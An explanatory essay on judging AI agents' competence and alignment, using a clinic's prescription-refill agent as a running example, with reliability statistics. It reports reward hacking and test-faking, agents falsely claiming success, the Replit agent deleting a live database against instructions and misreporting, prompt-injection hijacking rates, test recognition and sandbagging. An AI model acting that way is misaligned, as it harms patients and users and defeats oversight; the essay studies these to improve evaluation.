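A stricter way to check whether test success carries over to real work is to give a model real work and judge the results as an employer would. Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

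Epoch's staff marked the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague, so that 100% meant the group could safely hand the task over. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. As Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, work that meets 65% of the requirements still fails, because those may be the easy ones and someone has to find and fix the rest. Similarly, an agent at the clinic that got the patient, drug and dose right but overlooked the blood test would meet three of the four requirements and still approve a dangerous prescription.

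In November, Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results are about the same. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

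The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and worse where they had to use judgement. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them poor judges of whether they have finished. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and someone who read only the finished report might well have believed it.

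The choice of test can reverse the order of two models. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments, while Epoch's staff put it 17 points behind in their own test. Both results could be right, since the tests differed. Epoch tried only a small number of tasks from one unusual workplace, and its staff set the standard themselves. A buyer who wants an agent to handle prescriptions has no reason to assume either ranking will hold at the clinic.

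### Do improvements carry over?

A model may do worse at real work than on tests and still be improving at both. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. The best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch dropped one simple chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

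METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so the newer model's advantage carried over to the people using it. The experiment compared two models on one task, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

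Some evidence suggests that AI systems improve more slowly at real work than on tests. In METR's study of maintainers, models' scores rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly under human review than under automatic tests, though the difference largely disappeared when METR counted only the best models of their time. Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of task its agents could complete in real use, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. These results are a reason to expect next year's refill agent to be better, but by less than its benchmark scores will suggest.

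### Instructions in pieces and untidy surroundings

Studies that compare tests with jobs change many things at once, so it is hard to tell what causes the drop in performance. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2026) changed only how the instructions were delivered. The researchers took tasks that models usually solved when the whole instruction came in a single message, split each instruction into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time over a conversation. The performance of 15 models fell by 39% on average across six kinds of task, although they eventually received the same information. When all the pieces came in one message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the splitting itself did not cause the drop.

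Laban and colleagues ran every conversation several times and split the loss into two parts, aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles). Aptitude fell by about 16% while unreliability more than doubled, so the models could still do most of the tasks, but much less dependably. They tended to guess at a full answer before they had all the information, and then to build on that guess.

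Patients write this way. A woman might ask for her tablets, name the drug as methotrexate in a second message, and mention in a third that she hopes to become pregnant. Methotrexate can seriously harm an unborn child, so an agent that decided to approve the request after the second message would have to reverse its decision. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may wait longer before answering. The manager can easily check how her agent behaves by splitting some of her test requests into several messages.

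Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, apply the same idea to an agent's surroundings instead of its instructions. They used a simulated set of nine apps, including email and payments, and added four kinds of everyday trouble while keeping each task and its correct result the same. On average, 16 models solved 69.5% of the tasks without any of the trouble and 31.3% with all four kinds present. The table shows the average share of previously successful attempts that failed when each kind was added on its own, with an example that might occur at the clinic.

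| Trouble | At the clinic | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without authority asks for a change to the task | The doctor orders 28 tablets, and the patient's son emails to ask for 56 | 42.2% |
| An action fails without a clear outcome | The pharmacy link returns an error after an approval, and the agent sends it again without checking | 21.8% |
| A message asks for a change in an app outside the task | A note in the record asks the agent to move an appointment | 19.3% |
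| Text in a record contains a planted instruction | A line in a letter tells whoever reads it to send the tablets elsewhere | 9.7% |

Planted instructions may have done the least damage because developers have worked hard to make agents resist them. The son's email is harder to handle because it comes from a real person with a connection to the task. The second row also qualifies the Princeton finding that failing tools did most agents little harm. An agent can retry a call that has plainly failed, but if the pharmacy has already received the approval, retrying could give the patient a double supply.

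Lia and Dipta divide the loss the same way Laban and colleagues do, but find the opposite pattern. Most of the lost tasks were ones that a model no longer solved on any attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 93% of the undisturbed tasks in a single try, but only 44% with all four troubles present, even with four tries. Lia and Dipta call this a loss of capability, but the same models solved the same tasks when nothing interfered. Consistent failure is a better description, and it means that running the agent several times and taking a majority vote would not help.

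The strongest models lost the most percentage points, partly because they started with higher scores. The best five lost half of their successes, and the weakest five lost slightly more than half. GPT-6 Astra held up best, falling from 90.8% to 72.5%. When agents failed in the disturbed version, they claimed success in their final message 88% of the time on average, so the clinic could not rely on the agents' reports to find the failures.

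Lia and Dipta planted the troubles, and most refill requests will involve none of them, so these figures don't estimate how often agents fail at work. To forecast failures at her clinic, the manager would have to know how often each kind of trouble occurs there. She could count them over a month of ordinary requests.

### Leaked answers

A simpler reason a score can be too high is that the system had access to the answers. A Princeton University team found three such leaks when it audited its own setup for GAIA, a benchmark of web-browsing and file-handling tasks. First, each task's file contained the correct answer as well as the question. The program gave the agent only the question, but the agent could open the folder that held the file. Second, the path to some tasks' attachments included GAIA's name, so an agent could tell which well-known test it was taking. Third, because many tasks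 require web browsing, agents could visit sites that hold copies of the answers, and the team found many cases in which they went straight to those sites. The team has since removed the answers and the name and blocked the common sites.

Only the first and third routes revealed answers, but the benchmark's name made the third easier to use. Whether an agent that looks up answers is cheating or being resourceful depends on what it was told and what it was trying to do, but the effect is the same for the person reading the score.

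Test answers can also leak into a model's training. Witkin reports that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's original tasks, have public solutions that models may have learned. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that leaked material and faulty tests had made SWE-bench Verified a poor measure of progress among the best models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). Such leaks raise scores on some tasks but not others, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for them.

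The clinic has an advantage here because its patients' records are private and unlikely to be in any training data. It would lose that advantage if it sent the vendor all 500 test requests to help improve the agent. The manager should keep some back and add requests from recent weeks, after removing the notes that record the pharmacists' decisions.

### When tests understate ability

Faulty tests can also make a system look worse than it is. While looking for leaks, the Princeton team discovered that its agent had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because the setup lacked necessary software. A reader of the original scores might have concluded that the models couldn't handle spreadsheets. The setup also gave the agent a special function for reading files in restricted folders but none for writing them.

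Answer keys contain mistakes too. According to Lee, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a once-popular test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Automatic software tests may also reject good code, but METR's maintainers found this for only one of the 27 problems they checked. In that sample, the tests were far more often too lenient than too strict.

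Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the pharmacists' decisions in the clinic's test are wrong 2% of the time, independently of the agent's mistakes. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, about one in six of its apparent errors will be the pharmacists' mistakes. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, that share rises to about two in three.

The manager should therefore have a doctor review the requests on which the agent and the pharmacists disagreed, without telling the doctor who made which decision. If they disagreed on 30 of the 500 requests and the doctor sides with the agent on 12, the agent's measured error rate drops from 6% to 3.6%. But reviewing only the disagreements can never raise the agent's measured error rate, because it leaves out the requests that the agent and the pharmacists both got wrong. If the doctor also checks a sample of the 470 agreements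 and finds that 2% were mistakes, the 470 probably contain about nine errors, which raises the agent's rate to about 5.5%.

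## What if a competent system does something other than its task?

The manager now has an error rate she can defend, but it doesn't explain the errors. In some cases, the agent may have been able to decide the request correctly but used its ability for something else. Training may have given it a goal that its makers didn't intend. It may satisfy the check on its work without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Or an outsider may have taken control of it, for instance by hiding an instruction in a hospital letter. Better clinical knowledge wouldn't prevent any of these failures, which is partly why Manzini and colleagues say justified trust requires alignment as well as competence.

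### Trying and succeeding

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition separates a system that makes mistakes while trying to do what the person wants from one that is trying to do something else. An assistant who buys apples because she wrongly believes her employer likes them is still aligned with him. Learning his tastes would make her a better assistant but no more aligned. Christiano admitted that it is unclear how to apply a word like "trying" to an AI system, and he thought it was a mistake to assume that a system aims at whatever its training rewarded.

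In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent still skilfully made its way to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Its skill carried over to the new levels, but it had apparently learned to go right instead of to collect coins. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

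They define it by comparing two explanations of what a system does. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward, and the other as a device following a routine with no goal. If τ is the recorded sequence of situations and actions, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

*p*(τ | agent) > *p*(τ | device)

The recorded behaviour is more probable if the agent is seeking a goal than if it isn't. An agent that kept running into walls would also miss the coin, but no goal would explain its movements, so it would have failed because it lacked capability.

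A score alone may not show whether a system is partly skilled at its task or is doing something else. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent collected the coin in 59% of levels, but a program that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.5%, because a player heading right often hits the coin by accident. A different training method raised the score to 65%, which nearly tripled the margin over the random program, but the agent still missed the coin in 35% of levels.

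More varied training helps more. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But it is hard to know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, though its training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered.

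In the clinic's case, the vendor might have trained its agent on records in which a nurse had flagged every overdue blood test. The agent could have learned to refer flagged requests, and would then approve methotrexate for a patient with an overdue test if the nurse was away and nobody had flagged it. This differs from the case where the vendor rewarded a lack of complaints, because there the reward itself was wrong. The CoinRun agents were small networks trained on a single game, so their behavior shows that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal, but not how often this happens in today's language models.

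### Passing the check without doing the work

Suppose the pharmacy's software accepts a methotrexate approval only if the form shows a blood test from the past three months. If the patient hasn't had one, an agent could refer the request, or it could enter last Tuesday's date anyway. Entering the false date is reward hacking, because it satisfies the rule without serving the rule's purpose.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of such behaviour. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the cheating rates across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks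 developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

If 15 of the clinic's 300 weekly requests offered an opportunity to cheat, an agent that took 0.8% of them would cheat about once every eight weeks, and one that took 50.9% would cheat nearly eight times a week. But the manager can't assume that an agent will cheat as often at her clinic as it does in Gray Swan's scenarios, because the rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, the next lowest model 39%, and Grok 78%. Both tests still separate the worst models from the best.

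Cheating also depends on what an agent sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

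In most experiments, the agents worked in teams with a shared record of one another's code. The table shows how often agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated in different situations.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
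| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

Part of the explanation is that agents treated acceptance as permission. The sentence about what counts as accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat when they worked alone. Their instructions still banned cheating, and an employee who read both would not normally conclude that the ban had lapsed, even if the sentence arguably changed the task by telling agents how to get their work through. Agents can also learn how to cheat from a teammate's cheat, which may be why many copied cheats that had been rejected.

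Agents could keep cheating after the example they had seen was gone. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated.

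Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. When a teammate sent a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the cheat was labelled as accepted.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid doesn't treat this as evidence of a lasting difference between developers, because another study found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments used only programming problems with a fault the researcher had chosen, and most used a single model, so they don't show how often cheating would start or spread in a clinic.

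Testing one agent alone can miss the problem. If several refill agents share a log of approved requests, the manager should test them with the log visible and include in it an entry where an agent made up a blood test date. She should also delete any such entry from the real log, since marking it as a mistake may not stop other agents from copying it.

### Working for someone else

Martin and Mercer point out that human insiders can do the most harm when a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. The outsider gains the insider's access and knowledge of the organisation. An outsider can direct an AI agent without recruiting it, because the agent reads text from strangers as part of its job and may mistake some of it for an instruction from its employer. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

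Gray Swan's tracker measures how often an attacker succeeds in hijacking a model within 15 attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had one of the highest cheating rates, so a buyer needs both the hijacking rate and the cheating rate for the specific model on offer.

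The number of attempts matters as much as the rate. If each of the 15 attempts had the same independent chance of success, a 2.3% rate would mean about 0.16% per attempt, and an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some targets may resist every attempt. But an attacker who wants to fool a refill agent can write to every clinic that uses it, and needs only one success to get a drug sent to the wrong address.

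Contests to break AI agents suggest that no current model is immune to attack. In one contest, whose results Gray Swan published in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once (*Latest News*). In a larger contest a year earlier, instructions hidden in material such as emails and documents worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. In that contest, how capable a model was had little connection to how well it resisted attacks, so the clinic can't count on a more capable agent to resist them better.

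### The deleted database

An observer may be unable to tell from a single failure whether a system was incompetent or disregarded its instructions. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. It deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

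The incident looks like incompetence if the agent lost track of the instruction during a long session, misread an empty search result as a fault to repair, and didn't know how Replit's recovery system worked. If the agent still had the instruction available and went ahead anyway, it looks like disregard. Lemkin's report that the agent had also invented user records and misreported test results is some evidence of disregard, though language models also make things up when nothing is at stake. The agent's explanation that it had panicked does little to show which reading is right, because the model produced it after the event and it may not describe what caused the deletion.

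METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, collects cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Of 44 cases, 25 involve some of both. The list is good evidence that these things happen, but its scores, too, depend on someone's judgment of what the agent knew.

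An engineer with a copy of the system from just before the deletion could run the agent from that point a hundred times, then a hundred more with a reminder of the instruction as the last thing it read. If the reminder stopped the deletions, forgetting would be the likelier cause. If the agent still deleted the database, better memory would not fix the problem. The clinic manager could run the same test on a wrongly approved methotrexate request, and check the log to see whether the agent had opened the blood test before approving it.

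Replit announced that it would keep the databases developers experiment on separate from live ones. This protects customers whether the agent forgot its instructions or disregarded them, so Replit could act before knowing which had happened. The cause matters more when the clinic decides whether to give an agent more work, because an agent that forgets instructions may be safe with short tasks, while one that disregards them may not be.

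### Systematic and random error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to learn from repeated runs whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

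The two agents that each decide 90% of requests correctly differ in incoherence. On a pass-or-fail task with success rate *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, which is the sum of a bias² of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks has no variance, so its incoherence is 0. The agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has an error of 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 90%.

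Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest, though that second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the random part, as expected from statistics.

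Anthropic's "hot mess" paper concluded that future failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper uses "incoherence" both for its technical measure and in the ordinary sense, and that its experiments could not have supported conclusions about future alignment whichever way they had turned out. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure combines at least three kinds of failure that have different causes and need different fixes.

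The arithmetic partly supports the critics. On a single pass-or-fail task, incoherence is *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*), which equals the success rate *p*. An agent's measured incoherence therefore rises from 10% to 90% when its success rate does. This objection applies less to the comparison of longer and shorter runs, because accuracy barely differed between them.

A bigger problem is that neither part of the error corresponds to a motive. An agent that always mishandles methotrexate may just lack access to the blood tests, but all its error would count as bias. If an agent invents a test date in a third of its runs, much of its error would count as random, even though it invents the date for the same purpose each time. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks probably had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They expect such a mismatch, where it exists,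 to cause most of the error as models become more capable. The study is therefore good evidence that long tasks make results less predictable, but weak evidence that a system won't learn to avoid complaints at patients' expense.

### What a test can prove

An agent can't get 500 refill requests right by pretending to be able to, so if it succeeds without leaked answers or made-up dates, the manager knows that it has the ability. Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence, because an agent that behaves badly elsewhere can behave well whenever it has reason to. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and can underperform on purpose. The four possible results, passing or failing a test of ability and passing or failing a test of conduct, therefore differ in what they prove.

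| Result under test | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The agent does the task honestly | It has the ability, at least in those conditions |
| The agent fails the task | It may lack the ability, or may not have used it |
| The agent breaks a rule | It is able and liable to break that rule in similar conditions |
| The agent keeps the rules | It keeps them in that test, and perhaps only there |

Suppose a loyal agent behaves well in 99% of tests, and a disloyal one that usually recognises tests behaves well in 95%. Passing a test multiplies the odds that the agent is loyal by 0.99/0.95, or only about 1.04, while failing one divides them by five. If the tests are all similar, a hundred passes wouldn't help much more than one, because an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise the rest. Kevin's correct answers about vases counted for more because someone guessing would be unlikely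 to keep getting them right.

The manager can learn more from the agent's good conduct if tests are hard to tell from real work. She could mix a few invented patients into the live requests, with the same kinds of letters and spelling mistakes, and arrange for the pharmacy to cancel their orders. She can also review what the agent did on days when nobody had announced a test. For the same reason, a safety case (a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) needs more support than good behaviour in the developer's own tests.

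An evaluator also has to check that the system succeeded without cheating. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and other evaluators found that agents can use their tools to cheat. CAISI then built a tool that searches the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. At the clinic, the evaluator would check how the agent reached some of its correct decisions, as well as counting them.

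### A release stopped for conduct

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. In some tests it described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. Jain said the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*.

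The model had improved by one measure of usefulness. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. The two changes may be related. An agent that keeps going when it hits an obstacle will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are meant to stop it, such as a missing permission or an overdue blood test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions.

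OpenAI had slowed the release of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, because of what it might be able to do, whoever directed it. In August the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" abilities in cyberattack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). With GPT-6.1 Astra, the concern was how the model used its abilities when given ordinary tasks.

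The public account of the decision comes largely from OpenAI, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short or whether a rival would have released it. But OpenAI based the decision on misconduct in tests, which is hard to explain away. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. This may well reflect a real improvement, but a low rate in 25 scenarios is weaker evidence for one than a high rate would have been against it.

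### Is plain error the bigger problem?

A sceptic could say that this concern distracts from most of the harm AI systems do at present, which comes from getting things wrong. Models that gave the public poor medical advice or lost track of a conversation weren't pursuing some other goal. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes harms caused by incompetence from those caused by misdirected competence. It traces many of the familiar complaints about AI in policing and health care to incompetence, such as biased associations learned from unrepresentative data.

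The clinic's figures support the sceptic if the clinic chooses its model well. An agent that handles 300 requests a week and gets 5.5% of them wrong makes about 16 errors, while an agent with the lowest cheating rate Gray Swan reported would cheat about once in eight weeks. METR's list of 44 incidents is also tiny compared with the number of ordinary mistakes that AI systems must make every day, though it includes only cases that someone noticed and reported. A manager with one month to improve her agent should probably spend most of it on the records and the answer key.

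The balance depends on the model, though. At Grok 4.7's rate of 50.9%, cheating would add nearly eight bad decisions a week to the 16. It also shifts as models improve. If next year's agent makes a tenth as many plain errors but cheats as often as before, the harm from cheating will be ten times as large relative to the harm from error. Jha and colleagues add that reducing mistakes can worsen the other problem, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is also better at whatever else it may be pursuing.

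Error counts also leave out how much harm each error does. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can do far more damage than an incompetent one, which can only cause accidents. That contrast is weaker in medicine, where an accident can kill. But cheating is still worse than its frequency suggests, because an agent has reason to cheat mainly when a check blocks it, and the clinic puts its checks on dangerous drugs. Plain errors fall on all kinds of requests, including harmless ones. Cheating can also be harder to detect afterward. A doctor who reviews a methotrexate approval can find the overdue test if the agent misread the record, but if the agent made up the test date, she will find a recent one.

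## How much evidence would show that a system fails rarely enough?

Wrong approvals harm patients whether they come from mistakes or cheating, and the manager will accept at most one per ten thousand requests. Suppose the agent handles her 500 test requests without a wrong approval. An agent that wrongly approved one request in 200, fifty times her limit, would still have about an 8% chance of doing the same. She needs to know how many requests the agent must handle without a wrong approval before the result supports her claim.

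### The basic bound

Suppose every request carries the same probability *p* of a wrong approval, whatever happened on the others. The chance of getting through *n* requests without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the manager needs a run so long that an agent failing at exactly that rate would complete it cleanly only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

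The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For a limit of one in a thousand, the full formula gives 2,995 requests, or ten weeks of the clinic's work. For one in ten thousand, it gives about 30,000, or nearly two years of work. Her 500 requests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

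If one wrong approval occurs, she can continue the test, but she has to calculate the chance of seeing at most one. This raises the number of requests needed to show a failure rate below one in a thousand from 2,995 to about 4,740. With two failures, it is about 6,300. She must not restart the count after each failure, because any agent would eventually produce a clean run that way.

The 95% confidence level means that an agent that fails more often than the limit would pass the test less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular agent is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

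### Why aircraft software defeated the testers

Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours as a model of how safety engineers think. By the same formula, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 340 years for a thousand copies. The target is not excessive, because meeting it would still leave about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

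In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Waiting for the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. Common bugs appear early, and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. In one program from an earlier experiment, the projection met the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take more than 300,000 years.

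Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If an observer knows nothing about a program's failure rate before seeing it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Confidence in a much longer run would have to come mostly from what the observer believed beforehand.

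Butler and Finelli allow an exception for programs that can be tested much faster than they receive inputs in use, which partly covers the refill agent. A program that receives one input a day but takes a tenth of a second to test could meet their target with about 16 months of testing. The clinic could run its agent on 30,000 old requests in far less time than patients took to send them. But pharmacists would have to check the right decision for each request, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their own argument and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubts remained about whether the simulation and the answer key were right. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the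 evidence available.

### How many miles would a driverless car need?

Cars fail far more often than aircraft, so testing them enough to show they are safe is less impractical. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

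Showing that self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers takes the fewest miles if nobody dies during the test. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement. If it were only 5% lower, they would need 215 billion, because the distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so demonstrating a lower injury rate takes about one-seventieth of the distance. The human death rate also changes over time, and it fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

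Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale. This is right about deaths, but a company can keep collecting evidence after it starts carrying passengers, as Waymo has done.

### Using what is known beforehand

The test is rarely the only evidence. The clinic may know that its vendor checked the agent against thousands of simulated patients, and with Bayesian statistics it can use that knowledge to shorten the test. The usual Bayesian method requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins. Hardly anyone can justify one, and when failures are rare, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result.

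*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor has to state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε, and a lower bound on the rate. Many priors fit those statements, and the result is the lowest confidence that any of them gives after testing.

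For a clean run, the worst case is that a good agent only just meets the goal and a bad one only just exceeds the limit *p* that the manager wants to claim, since these two are the hardest to tell apart. The odds that the claim is true are then at least

θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − *p*)]^*n*

and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Suppose the manager wants to claim a rate below one in a thousand, and the goal was one in ten thousand.

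| Confidence before testing that the agent meets the goal | Clean requests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 3,270 |
| 80% | About 1,730 |
| 90% | About 830 |

With strong earlier evidence, she can cut the test by more than two thirds. With weak evidence, the conservative method requires slightly more requests than the basic bound. If she began with 80% confidence and a floor of one in a million, a single wrong approval raises the requirement from 1,730 requests to about 8,500, well above the 4,740 needed under the ordinary calculation. The increase is this large because the worst case is now that a good agent would be nearly perfect. A nearly perfect agent would hardly ever have produced the failure she saw, so the failure is strong evidence that the agent isn't good.

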